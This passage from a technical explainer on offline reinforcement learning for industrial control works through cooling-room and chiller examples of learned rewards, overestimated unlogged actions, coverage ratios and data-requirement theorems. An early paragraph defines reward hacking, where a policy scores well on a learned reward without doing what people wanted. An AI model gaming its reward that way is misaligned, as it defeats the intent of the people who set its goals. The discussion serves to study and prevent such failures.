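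Emerson and colleagues ran their tests on three simulated patients with computer-generated curves, and labelled about three weeks of the six months of data. The resulting controller reduced a standard measure of glucose risk by 15% compared with a type of controller common in commercial devices. They preferred curves to the more common method of having people pick the better of two stretches of data, because that choice does not show which doses made the difference. Similarly, an incident report that names only the shift does not show which actions led to the incident.

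People's time is limited, so it matters which records they label. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) divides the loss in performance into one part set by the existing data and another caused by uncertainty about the reward. Labels reduce the second part most in states that the best policy would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so the method selects records that have an uncertain predicted reward and can lead to states with a high estimated value. It needed fewer labels than other selection rules to perform well. For a plant, this suggests asking managers more about the unusual but efficient conditions that a better policy might reach, and less about thousands of similar nights.

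A learned reward introduces new errors, and a policy that maximises it will tend to exploit them. This is *reward hacking*, where a policy scores well on the reward without doing what people wanted. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) identifies two types caused by statistical fluctuations in preference data. Chance alone can make a poor option look better than a good one. Suppose judges compare the two three times, and each judgment has a 70% chance of being correct. The poor option will win the majority about 22% of the time. With ten poor options, each compared separately in this way, the chance that at least one wins is about 91%.

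*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) tests the effect of bad labels by reversing 10%, 20% or 40% of the clear preferences and training a reward on the result. It then measures how closely the learned reward correlates with the benchmark's true reward, and how well a policy trained on the learned reward performs. A plant has no true reward for comparison, which leaves only the policy's performance, but a policy can perform well even when its reward is wrong.

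### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They trained about 16,000 policies with five offline methods, on simulated walking robots and robot-arm tasks. The table gives some of the walking results, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. ATAC and CQL are two of the learning methods, and "copying" is behaviour cloning.

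| Robot, data and method | Average in the data | Copying | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-quality data, ATAC | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, varied data, ATAC | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert data, ATAC | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Walker, medium-quality data, CQL | 62.0 | 68.1 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |

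In the first row, the policies trained on wrong rewards did better than the one trained on the true reward, and about twice as well as the data. In the other rows, training on a wrong reward lowered the score by 24 to 80 points.

The explanation lies in both the learning method and the way the data were collected. Offline methods are often pessimistic, meaning they use low estimates for the value of actions that the data poorly support. A pessimistic learner therefore favours behaviour that it can continue for a long time without leaving the data. The hopper is a one-legged robot, and each run ends when it falls. In the medium-quality data, the long runs also have high scores, so a policy that stays within the data has to hop well, whatever the reward. Li, Misra and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method comes close to maximising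 the reward it receives, subject to staying within the data. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the method therefore learns a good policy even from a wrong reward.

The half-cheetah's runs always last the full 1,000 steps, so staying within the data does not separate good movement from bad. The varied hopper data contain many ways to stay upright, some of them slow, and the learner needs a correct reward to choose between them. More varied data can therefore make a wrong reward more harmful, even though they help a learner with the right one.

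Some correct information did reach these policies. For each dataset and each wrong reward, the team tried several degrees of pessimism in the simulator and kept the one with the best true score. A plant cannot do that without testing policies on the equipment. The team also removed the falls from the hopper and walker data when training on wrong rewards. Otherwise a policy could have fallen and still stayed within the data. Likewise, a policy trained on a plant log that includes shutdowns could stay close to the data and still cause a shutdown. Removing the falls does not by itself explain the hopper result, because with the true reward it raised ATAC's score only from 84.8 to 88.1.

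In a separate experiment on 16 simulated safety tasks, Li, Misra and colleagues deleted every record with a constraint cost and trained ordinary offline methods on the rest. One of these, ATAC, stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, while the best specialised safety method for each task did so on seven. But ATAC's cost was more than five times the limit on two tasks, so training only on safe records did not guarantee a safe policy.

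In later simulations of insulin dosing by Emerson and colleagues, the controller also performed well despite errors in the labels. However, their method kept the controller close to a policy trained on a standard measure of glucose risk, so a sensible reward still influenced the doses.

The main consequence for an engineer is that a policy's good behaviour does not show that its reward is correct. Suppose a pessimistic learner in the cooling room gets the reward with its sign reversed, so that low fan earns 1 and full fan earns 3. It avoids low fan in a hot room because the log has no record of that combination, and it always runs the fan on full. The policy never causes a shutdown, so it would pass a trial that checked only for shutdowns, but its true value is −30, compared with −13.35 for the operators.

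A similar doubt applies to the data-centre test, in which larger temperature weights made little difference. The weights may have been well chosen, or the policy might have kept the room cool under almost any temperature penalty because the training method holds it close to the logged actions. The log's influence can also be harmful. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that if the data are biased away from what the user wants, even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour.

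They recommend training with wrong rewards as well as the intended one and comparing the results. In a plant, engineers can compare the actions each policy chooses in logged states, without running any of the policies. If the actions hardly differ, the reward is having little effect. Engineers can also test the reward against facility managers' judgments of past episodes. Managers find it easier to judge particular situations than to write rules, so they can rank the episodes in pairs, including some with breaches, and engineers can check whether the reward ranks each pair the same way.

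## Why a learner overvalues actions missing from the log

A learner can choose disastrous actions even when the records are clean and the reward is correct. To improve on the operators, it has to estimate the value of actions they never took, and its estimates tend to be too high. The error then spreads to its estimates for actions that the log covers well.

### How the overestimate arises

Q-learning is the family of methods to which fitted Q iteration belongs. For each transition, the training target is:

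target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over every action a′ available in the next state, whether or not the log contains it. The model has no data for an unlogged action, so its estimate depends on how it generalises from other states and actions.

Such an estimate can be too high or too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues point out that taking the maximum turns errors in both directions into a lasting overestimate. Suppose two actions have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low, independently of the other. The larger estimate is 3 too high three times out of four, so on average it is 1.5 too high. With ten such actions, the largest estimate is 3 too high in all but about one case in a thousand.

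Industrial controllers choose among far more actions than that. The data-centre system described earlier sets 22 fan speeds and valve openings at once. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be about 4.2 million combinations, and a log of 180,000 records could contain at most about 4% of them.

The next round of training builds on the inflated targets. Researchers call this use of a model's own estimates as targets *bootstrapping*. It carries the error backwards in time, so a state that leads to an overvalued state becomes overvalued too, as does the state before it. If every maximum adds 1.5 and the discount is 0.9, the overestimate e settles where e = 0.9 × (e + 1.5), which gives 13.5.

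### The error in the cooling room

The cooling-room log contains three of the four state-action pairs, and low fan in a hot room is missing. Suppose an engineer uses a simple model that adds a term for the state to a term for the action:

Q(s, a) = u(s) + v(a)

Assume the log is long enough for its averages to match the true probabilities. Training starts with every Q-value at zero, so the first targets are the immediate rewards, which are −1 for low fan in a normal room and −3 for full fan in either state. The model fits all three exactly. Full fan has the same target in both states, so the two state terms are equal, and the model gives low fan a value of −1 in a hot room, the same as in a normal room.

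In the second round, the best next action appears to be low fan whichever state comes next, with a value of −1. Every target therefore gains 0.9 × (−1), and the model again fits the three logged pairs exactly. Further rounds repeat the pattern:

| Round | Normal, low | Normal, full | Hot, full | Hot, low (unlogged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | −1.9 | −3.9 | −3.9 | −1.9 |
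| 3 | −2.71 | −4.71 | −4.71 | −2.71 |
| 10 | −6.51 | −8.51 | −8.51 | −6.51 |
| Limit | −10 | −12 | −12 | −10 |
| True value, with the best policy afterwards | −11.65 | −13.49 | −13.49 | −50.71 |

The limit follows from V = −1 + 0.9V, where V is the value of the best action in either state. The learner therefore chooses low fan everywhere and predicts a value of −10, which is higher than −11.65, the true value of the best policy.

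To find what this policy is really worth, start with the hot room. Each step there costs 1, plus a one-in-five chance of the 200 penalty, and the process continues with probability 0.8:

H = −1 − 0.2 × 200 + 0.9 × 0.8 × H = −41 + 0.72H

That gives H = −41 / 0.28 = −146.43. In the normal room:

N = −1 + 0.9 × (0.9N + 0.1H) = −1 + 0.81N − 13.18

N = −14.18 / 0.19 = −74.62. The logging policy's value was −13.35, so the total penalty is more than five times what the operators incurred.

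The usual checks would not catch this error. The model fits every logged pair perfectly, and it would fit later records from the same operators equally well, because they never use low fan in a hot room. Yet its value for low fan in a normal room, the most common pair in the log, is wrong by 1.65. The error comes from the missing pair, whose overestimated value enters the calculation when the learner takes the maximum over actions in a hot room.

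Leaving unlogged actions out of the targets fixes only part of the problem. The three logged pairs then get their correct values, but the additive model still gives low fan in a hot room a value of −11.65, above the −13.49 for full fan. If the finished policy can choose any action, it still runs the fan on low. Fujimoto and colleagues show the same failure in a two-state problem where the best policy alternates between two actions. An older method trained on a log of that policy learns the correct value of each logged pair. But it estimates each action's value only from records of that action, so it picks the same action in both states.

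A more flexible model doesn't solve the problem either. If the learner keeps a separate value for each state-action pair, with no generalisation, nothing in the log changes the value for low fan in a hot room, so it keeps its starting value. If that value is zero, a hot room appears to carry no penalty, and the predicted value of always running low fan becomes −1 / 0.19 = −5.26, which is even more optimistic. Starting at −1,000, an extreme form of the pessimism that many offline methods use, would produce the best policy. Fujimoto and colleagues prove more generally that, on a fixed log, this kind of Q-learning solves a different problem, in which every unlogged action ends the process and gives its starting value as the reward.

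### How online learning corrects the error

An online learner with the same model would run the fan on low in a hot room and record what happened. Four times out of five, the room would stay hot and the reward would be −1, as the model predicts. One time in five, the process would end with a reward of −201. The average target for this pair would be −41 + 0.72 × (−10) = −48.2, against a prediction of −10. The additive model can't fit all four pairs at once, so engineers would also see its training error rise.

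Overestimates can be useful online because they lead the learner to try actions it has little data on. But the learner needs at least one shutdown to correct an overestimate of low fan. Starting from a normal room, always running low fan leads to a shutdown after 15 steps on average.

The target of −48.2 never appears in an offline learner's data. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) shows how errors can build up: the error in a Q-value after one round is at most that round's fitting error plus γ times the largest expected error at any next action. If the fitting error were as large as D everywhere, the total could reach D / (1 − γ), or ten times D at a discount of 0.9. In the cooling room, the fitting error is zero at the three logged pairs and 38.2 at the missing one. Training reduces errors only at logged pairs, so the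 error of 38.2 remains.

### The 2019 experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens with deep neural networks. They used DDPG, a method that trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to choose actions with high estimates. The main task was to make the simulated one-legged hopper move forward. They trained learners on fixed or shared data in three settings, each with a million time steps and five random starts:

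- **Final buffer.** One learner trained online with a lot of random noise added to its actions, to make the data varied. A new learner then trained on the complete record.
- **Concurrent.** Two learners trained side by side on the same growing record, but only one of them controlled the robot.
- **Imitation.** A fully trained learner produced all the data, and a new one trained on it.

In all three settings, the learner that did not control the robot performed much worse than the one that did, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. When trained on expert data, it soon began choosing actions the expert never took.

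The concurrent setting gives the clearest evidence. Both learners used the same algorithm and the same records, so neither the amount nor the quality of the data explains the gap between them, which appeared in every trial. The two networks started from different random values, so they overvalued different actions. When the learner in control overvalued an action, it tried the action and added the result to the record. The other learner's mistakes went untested unless the learner in control made the same ones.

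Kumar and colleagues trained another standard method, soft actor-critic, on expert data from the simulated half-cheetah. The policies earned negative returns while their estimated values were large and positive. *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning* (Kumar, 2019) reports that no run succeeded and that increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 records did not fix the problem. In the larger run, performance got worse as training continued and the Q-values diverged. Because more data normally reduces *overfitting*, where a model learns the accidents of a small dataset, overfitting seems an unlikely cause, despite the resemblance.

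The team also compared datasets of a million transitions each from random, half-trained and near-optimal policies. A learner with no protection against unlogged actions often did well on the random data and failed on the near-optimal data. Random data include the results of bad actions as well as good ones, whereas an expert's log contains few mistakes. A plant with consistent, skilled operators may therefore have a worse log for training such a learner than one with erratic operators, although its log is better to imitate.

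*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports similar failures on several Atari games, using data from a single logging policy. The existing algorithms scored below both that policy and a standard online learner. The methods with the best scores also had stable value estimates, which fits the explanation.

Ordinary Q-learning can work offline. Fujimoto and colleagues found that DDPG learned two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from 5,000 random steps. Levine and colleagues cite a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further online training improved it considerably. DDPG succeeded on the small tasks because random actions covered most of what could happen. On larger tasks, such as walking, where a robot that moves its joints at random falls over, random actions rarely reach the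 states that matter.

### Drift into unfamiliar states

When it runs, a policy can also fail by reaching states that are not in the log. Levine and colleagues note that this causes no errors while a standard Q-learning method is training, because every state it uses comes from the log.

The cooling-room example doesn't show this problem because it has only two states. In a real room, temperature varies continuously. Suppose the operators always switch to full fan at 27°C, so the log contains no temperatures above 28°C. A policy that leaves the fan on low may let the room reach 30°C or 33°C. At those temperatures, even full fan is an unlogged action, and the log contains no evidence that it would still cool the room in one step.

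Small errors can have the same effect. The earlier result for imitation showed that the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short derivation. Suppose a learner imitating an expert makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar states. After its first mistake it cannot recover, and it loses one unit of reward at that step and at every later one.

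The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), because the copy must get the previous t − 1 steps right. A run of H steps then has H − t + 1 steps left, counting the current one. The expected loss is therefore:

Hε + (H − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(H−1)

Each factor of (1 − ε) is at most 1, so the sum is at most ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2. This grows with the square of H, because a longer run offers more chances for a first mistake and also leaves more time to suffer from it. The loss can't exceed H, the length of the run. If the copy could recover after each mistake, it would lose only Hε. With an error rate of 0.1%, the expected losses are:

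| Steps in the run | Never recovers | Recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

At five-minute steps, 100 steps is a little over eight hours.

This calculation assumes a fixed error rate, but a larger log should reduce it. For a problem with S states and a log of N expert runs, each H steps long, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the loss from copying a consistent expert is at most proportional to SH²/N. This limit falls tenfold with ten times as many runs and rises fourfold when each run is twice as long. In the worst case, no method can do better, even if it can ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches.

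That worst case allows the expert to follow a different rule at every time step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the expected loss grows only linearly in H if the expert uses one rule throughout. Suppose the learner picks, from a finite list of candidate rules, one that agrees with the expert on every step of N runs. A rule that departed from the expert in many runs would probably have done so in one of those N. The chance of any departure in a new run is therefore roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates divided by N, and it does not increase with the length of the run. A run with a departure loses at most H, so the expected loss grows in proportion to H.

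In experiments by Foster and colleagues with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss as a share of the possible reward did not grow with longer runs. Human operators are less consistent than these experts, and Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general for experts who act partly at random. Growth becomes linear again if a single wrong action reduces the reward only slightly once the expert's behaviour resumes. In a plant, that depends on whether the process settles back after a wrong setting or shuts down.

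These results apply to a policy that tries to copy the log. An offline learner deliberately departs from the log wherever it estimates that another action is better. The always-low policy departs from the operators' actions at every hot step, so its error rate would be far higher than 0.1%.

### When more data helps

More records from the same operators make estimates for the logged actions more precise and add examples of actions the operators rarely take. If the operators chose low fan in one hot step out of a thousand, a log with 1,000 hot steps would contain about one example, and a log with 100,000 would contain about a hundred.

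If the operators never choose an action in some state, a longer log will still contain no examples of it there. This is common under automatic control, because a fixed rule always gives the same action under the same conditions. If a controller always switches to full fan at 27°C, ten more years of records would contain no data on leaving the fan on low at that temperature. The extra records would only make the learner's wrong prediction more stable, since the additive model predicts −10 even with unlimited data.

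Records from a different source can help much sooner. Another site may have used a different rule, or operators may have overridden the controller during a fault. Twenty records of low fan in a hot room would have about a 99% chance of including at least one shutdown. One shutdown among the twenty would be enough for a model with a separate value for each state-action pair to rank full fan higher. Collecting those records on purpose would cause four shutdowns on average.

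## Checking whether the log covers what a policy needs

An overvalued action does no harm if the finished policy never chooses it. Engineers therefore need to know whether the log contains the situations a particular policy would create. Theorists have an exact measure of this, but engineers can rarely calculate it for a working plant, so they have to rely on rougher checks.

### The coverage ratio

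For a given policy and state-action pair, divide the share of time that the policy would spend at the pair by the pair's share of the log. The *coverage ratio* is the largest value this gives for any pair:

C = max over all (s, a) of d_policy(s, a) / d_log(s, a)

Theorists call this ratio the *concentrability coefficient*. It is 1 for the logging policy and infinite for any policy that visits even one state-action pair missing from the log.

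Under the operators' policy, the cooling room goes from normal to hot with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per step, and a hot room always returns to normal at the next step. In the long run, the room is therefore normal 1/1.09, or 91.7%, of the time. Under the best policy, the probability of going from normal to hot is 0.1, so the room is normal 1/1.1, or 90.9%, of the time.

| State and action | Share of the log | Best policy's share | Ratio |
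|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, low fan | 82.6% | 90.9% | 1.10 |
| Normal, full fan | 9.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Hot, full fan | 8.3% | 9.1% | 1.10 |
| Hot, low fan | 0 | 0 | Not needed |

The best policy's coverage ratio is therefore about 1.10. (Theorists usually give later steps less weight, as they do with rewards, but here that changes the ratio by only about 0.01.) Always running the fan on full has a ratio of 10.9, because the fan runs on full in a normal room in only 9.2% of the log. Always running it on low has an infinite ratio.

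A finite ratio can still be very large. Suppose the operators had used low fan in 1% of hot steps, and the room restarted in the normal state after each shutdown. The always-low policy would keep the room hot a third of the time, but only about 0.08% of the records would show low fan in a hot room, so the ratio would be about 400.

A log can cover a new policy even if it contains no whole runs that look like that policy's. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the example of a system with one state and two actions, where the logging policy picks an action at random at each step. A run of 20 steps that uses only the first action would occur about once in a million runs. But half of all records show that action, so the policy that always takes it has a coverage ratio of only 2.

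Jiang and Xie also explain that the ratio is generally unknown because the time a policy spends in each state depends on how the plant responds to it, which the learner is trying to find out.

### Two rooms with the same log

An infinite ratio can make the problem impossible to solve. Imagine two versions of the cooling room that differ only in what happens when the fan is set to low in a hot room. In the dangerous version, this causes a shutdown one time in five, as before. In the safe version, it costs 1 and always returns the room to normal.

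The operators never use low fan in a hot room, so any given log is equally likely under either version. An algorithm that uses only the log must therefore choose the same policy in both, even though the best policy differs. In the safe room, the always-low policy receives a reward of −1 at every step, so its value is −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10.

| Policy | Value in the dangerous room | Value in the safe room |
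|---|---|---|
| Always low | −74.62 | −10 |
| Low in normal, full in hot | −11.65 | −11.65 |

Randomizing the choice hardly helps. If an algorithm picks always-low with probability p, its expected loss against the best policy is 62.97p in the dangerous room and 1.65(1 − p) in the safe one. The larger of the two losses is smallest when p is about 2.6%, where it is 1.61, compared with 1.65 when the algorithm never picks always-low.

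The additive model in the last section was wrong because adding a state term to an action term amounted to assuming that the room was safe. The model gave low fan a value of −10 and full fan a value of −12 in both states, which are the exact values for the safe room.

Determining which room is the real one requires information from outside the log, such as an engineer's explanation of why the operators never turn the fan down.

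### Covering one good policy or all of them

*All-policy coverage* means that every policy the learner might choose has a reasonably small coverage ratio. *Single-policy coverage* requires this of only one good policy. The cooling-room log has single-policy coverage, with a ratio of 1.10. It would have all-policy coverage only if the operators had also run the fan on low in a hot room.

Even a log designed for all-policy coverage may be unable to provide it. Jiang and Xie describe a system in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With two actions and 20 steps, there are more than a million final states, and whatever the log contains, some policy has a ratio of at least a million.

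An ordinary learner needs all-policy coverage because it picks the policy with the highest estimated value, so a single inflated estimate for a badly supported policy can make it choose the wrong one. A pessimistic learner calculates a lower bound on each policy's value and picks the policy with the highest bound. Suppose the bound for the best supported policy in the cooling room is −12, slightly below its true value of −11.65. The learner will pick a policy with a bound of at least −12, so that policy's true value is also at least −12. Poor estimates for other policies do no harm as long as their bounds are below their true values.

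Jiang and Xie state both guarantees in the same form. With high probability, the learned policy falls short of a comparison policy by at most a constant times:

V_max / (1 − γ) × √(C × log(|F| × |Π| / δ) / n)

Here V_max is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of records, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. |F| and |Π| are the numbers of value functions and policies the learner considers. For the ordinary learner, C is the largest coverage ratio of any candidate policy, while for the pessimistic learner, C is the comparison policy's coverage ratio.

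The comparison policy doesn't have to be the best one. If the cooling room is in fact safe, the log does not cover the best policy, but the guarantee still holds against the policy worth −11.65. The learner falls 1.65 short of the best policy because the operators never tried the better action. Later sections describe algorithms that implement pessimism.

### How much data a learner needs

Because the bound contains the square root of C/n, halving the error takes four times as many records. For the same guarantee, the number of records needed grows in proportion to the coverage ratio, so a policy with a ratio of 400 needs about 360 times as many as one with a ratio of 1.10.

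More exact results exist for problems with a finite number of states and actions. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, consider runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. To come within ε of the best policy, the number of runs has to grow as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

- **Single-policy coverage:** H³ × S × C / ε², where S is the number of states and C is the best policy's coverage ratio.
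- **Every reachable pair covered:** H³ / (d × ε²), where d is the smallest share of the log that any reachable pair has.

Suppose a plant has 1,000 states, the best policy has a ratio of 1.1, and the rarest reachable pair appears in one record per million. Then S × C is 1,100 and 1/d is a million, about 900 times as large. In both cases, doubling the length of the run requires eight times as much data.

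These are worst-case figures. Yin and Wang also derive a bound that adds up the contribution of each pair, in proportion to:

(the best policy's share of the pair) × √(variance of the outcome / (the pair's share of the log × n))

A poorly covered pair therefore matters little if the policy seldom visits it. Actions with predictable outcomes also need few records. In the cooling room, running the fan on full always returns the room to normal, so most of the data is needed to estimate how often a normal room becomes hot with the fan on low. Relying on few records is risky if they omit a rare harm, because the outcome then looks more predictable than it is.

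The choice of method also affects how much data is needed. According to Chen and colleagues, methods that estimate how the system behaves and then plan with that estimate can reach the theoretical limit even when data are scarce, while standard versions of Q-learning fall short of it in some cases.

### What the value model must be able to represent

Real plants have too many states to learn a separate value for each, so learners use a model that generalises across states. The guarantees then depend on the model as well as the log.

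*Realizability* means that some setting of the model's parameters gives the true values. The additive cooling-room model doesn't meet this condition because it can't fit all four state-action pairs at once.

In ordinary prediction, realizability and sufficiently varied data are enough. Reinforcement learning usually also needs *Bellman completeness*, which means that for any value function the model can represent, it can also represent the average targets computed from that function for the next round of training.

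A two-state example shows why. All rewards are zero, the first state always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. The model has one parameter, w, and values the first state at w and the second at 2w. The true values are both zero, so the model is realizable with w = 0. Training starts at w = 1 with a discount of 0.9 and an equal number of records from each state. Both targets are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, but the model can't give the two states equal values unless both are zero. The least-squares fit is w = (1 × 1.8 + 2 × 1.8) / (1² + 2²) = 1.08. Each round multiplies w by 1.08, so after 100 rounds it is about 2,200. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result of this kind, in which training diverges despite unlimited data and a realizable model with one parameter.

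In ordinary prediction, you can replace a model that is too simple with a larger one. This may not help in offline reinforcement learning, because the larger model includes more value functions, and their targets may lie outside it. Jiang and Xie call this a major difficulty in choosing between models.

A simple model can also make coverage look better than it is. Jiang and Xie show that, for a model that is linear in a set of features, the log only has to vary in the feature directions that matter for the policy. A refined coverage ratio can then be finite even when the plain one is infinite. In the additive cooling-room model, the estimate for low fan in a hot room is the hot-full value plus the normal-low value minus the normal-full value. If the noise is the same for every pair, this estimate is as precise as if 4% of the log showed low fan in a hot room, but the log has no such records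 and the estimate is wrong by a wide margin.

### When coverage and a correct model are not enough

Several theorems show that conditions that sound sufficient are not. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) sets out two of the main theorems. The first assumes that a linear model with d features can represent the value of every policy, and that the log varies in every feature. Even then, some problems need on the order of (d/2)^H records, where H is the number of steps, to come within 0.5 of the best value with 90% probability. For ten features and 20 steps, that is about 95 trillion records.

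The other theorem, from Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, concerns a case where every policy has a coverage ratio of at most 16 and the model can represent every policy's value. Even then, the number of records needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, which can be arbitrarily large. The cause is what they call *over-coverage*, where the log includes states that no policy could reach. Che's example is a cleaning robot whose data include records of it sitting on a shelf. The learner can't distinguish such irrelevant records from relevant ones, and they distort its value estimates.

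A plant log normally consists of whole runs of real operation, so it contains no unreachable states. Che cites a 2024 proof that, with whole runs and a linear model, the same conditions are enough. The number of runs needed is proportional to C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε², so doubling the run length H multiplies that number by 128. Careless data preparation can lose the advantage of whole runs, for example by joining records across a gap and creating transitions that never happened.

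Both theorems concern models that may lack Bellman completeness. A newer result shows that completeness doesn't always help when the log covers only one good policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions* (Mao, 2023) gives an example of how learning can fail in this case. From the starting state, going right leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. Going left twice leads to a slightly larger reward at every step, starting one step later. With a discount of 0.9, both routes are worth exactly 9. The log covers only the right-hand route. For a learner with the exact best values for the covered states, the two actions tie at the start, so it may go left. It then reaches a state that the log doesn't cover, chooses the wrong action and earns nothing.

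*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) derives a general limit from a near-tie. In its problem, the first action leads through one of many intermediate states to either state A or state B. In B, the logged action earns the full reward. In A, only one of two unlogged actions earns it, and nothing in the log indicates which one. A and B therefore have the same best value, and the learner must find out which first action leads to B.

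The learner can look for the small difference in immediate reward between the two first actions, which takes about 1/Δ² records for a difference of Δ. Otherwise it has to find the same intermediate state in two separate records, one showing how the system reached it and the other showing where it went next. That takes about as many records as the square root of the number of states. Liu and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least the smaller of these two amounts, multiplied by 1/ε, up to a constant. With a difference of 0.01 and ten billion states, the smaller amount is 10,000 records. This bound holds even though the learner has only four candidate value functions, one of them is correct, the set is Bellman complete, and the best policy has a coverage ratio of at most 2.

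The result doesn't contradict the pessimistic guarantee above, which requires a model that can represent the value of every candidate policy and not only the best one. The main combinations are:

| What the log covers | What the value model can represent | Is a practical amount of data always enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature of a linear model | Every policy's value | No |
| Every policy, in separate transitions | Every policy's value | No |
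| Every policy, in whole runs | Every policy's value, with a linear model | Yes |
| Every policy | Bellman complete | Yes |
| One best policy | The best policy's value, and Bellman complete | No |
| One good policy | Every candidate's value, and Bellman complete for the good policy | Yes, with pessimism |

A "no" means that some problems of that kind, though not all, need an impractical amount of data. Liu and colleagues also identify conditions that make the fifth case solvable, such as a clear gap in value between the best action and the next best. Engineers can rarely confirm any of these conditions for a neural network trained on a plant log, so a good coverage ratio does not guarantee success.

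### Counting records

The simplest check is to divide the log into operating regimes and count how often each action appears in each one. For a chiller plant, the regimes might be bands of outdoor temperature and cooling load. Counting separate days or episodes is better than counting records, because a five-hour heatwave afternoon yields 60 five-minute records but is only one afternoon. If an action never appears in a regime, the gap matters only if the new policy would take that action there, so engineers should repeat the count for the actions the trained policy chooses.

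Counting records by regime is practical for only two or three variables at a time. The chiller controller uses 50 state variables, and splitting each into a high and a low half would give more than a quadrillion regimes, for about 10,000 records a month. With only a few variables, a regime can look well covered even though all its records come from days when a particular chiller was off. Checking each setting separately can hide even larger gaps. If 12 settings always switch between high and low together, each one shows its full range, but the log contains only two of the 4,096 possible combinations.

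### Density models and estimated logging policies

A density model estimates how common each combination of state and action is in the log, using all the variables at once. Engineers can then flag any combination with a low score. But ordinary variation in many variables can hide an extreme value in one. The chiller model has 62 inputs, counting both state variables and actions. Suppose they were independent and normally distributed, and a policy chose one setting four standard deviations from its average. A value that extreme would occur for that setting in about one of every 16,000 records, but about one in ten ordinary records would score at least as low on density over all 62 inputs.

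Estimating the logging policy is usually more informative. This means training a model to predict the probability of each action in a given state. If the new policy often picks actions to which the model assigns a very low probability, coverage is poor. If the model predicts the logged actions almost perfectly, those actions hardly varied within any state, and the log contains little evidence about alternatives.

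These models rarely give any action a probability of exactly zero. If a log has 1,000 hot steps, all with full fan, a common correction for small samples adds one imaginary record of each action. The estimated probability of low fan is then 1/1,002, so a coverage ratio that is actually infinite appears large but finite.

The estimate also covers only one decision at a time. At each of 12 steps, a policy might choose an action that the operators took half the time in that state. Each choice looks well supported, but the operators would have made all 12 choices in a row only once in 4,096 attempts, so the policy may end up in states that the log barely contains. Jiang and Xie make the same criticism of methods that only keep a policy's action probabilities close to the operators'.

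### Disagreement between models

Engineers can also train several networks on the same log and compare their predictions. The networks should agree where data are plentiful, but where data are scarce, their different random starting points should lead to different predictions. For the chiller controller, Luo and colleagues gave each network different starting weights and a different order of training data, then used the spread of the predictions to measure uncertainty. The controller added a multiple of the spread to each predicted sensor reading before checking it against the limit. It usually did the same with predicted energy use, so uncertain actions appeared to use more energy.

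However, networks can agree because they share an assumption. With a long enough log, additive models of the cooling room would all give low fan in a hot room a value of −10, whatever their starting points, because in an additive model the values of the three logged pairs determine the fourth. Their agreement would come from the form of the model and not the data. Jiang and Xie note that reliable uncertainty estimates for individual predictions are hard to obtain beyond simple linear models.

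### The chiller models that ignored the actions

Good predictions on held-out records are no evidence of coverage either. Luo and colleagues trained their early chiller models on less than a year of data from the plant's controller, which followed fixed rules without randomness and never changed many of its settings. The models had low error even though they ignored the actions. When the team changed a trained model's action inputs, its predictions often did not change at all.

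The usual error measure may barely change when a model ignores a setting that affects the outcome. Suppose a pump setting changes power use by 20 kilowatts, but the controller changed that setting in only 1% of records. A model that accounts for the setting has a typical error of 10 kilowatts, and one that ignores it has a typical error of about 10.2. Few engineers would notice the difference, but the second model is useless for choosing the setting.

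The team's tests against known physics revealed this failure. Luo and colleagues call them unit tests, like the small automatic tests that programmers write for software. They worked out each expected response from engineers' knowledge and from past records under similar conditions. For example, they took records within a narrow range of outdoor conditions and compared energy use with one and two chillers running. At a cooling load of about 200 tons, two chillers used more energy than one, and at 800 tons they used less. The matching test changed only the number of chillers in a single record.

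As the number of tests grew, Luo and colleagues combined them into one score. They scaled each relationship, then averaged the gaps between predicted and expected changes. This score, rather than ordinary prediction error, became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

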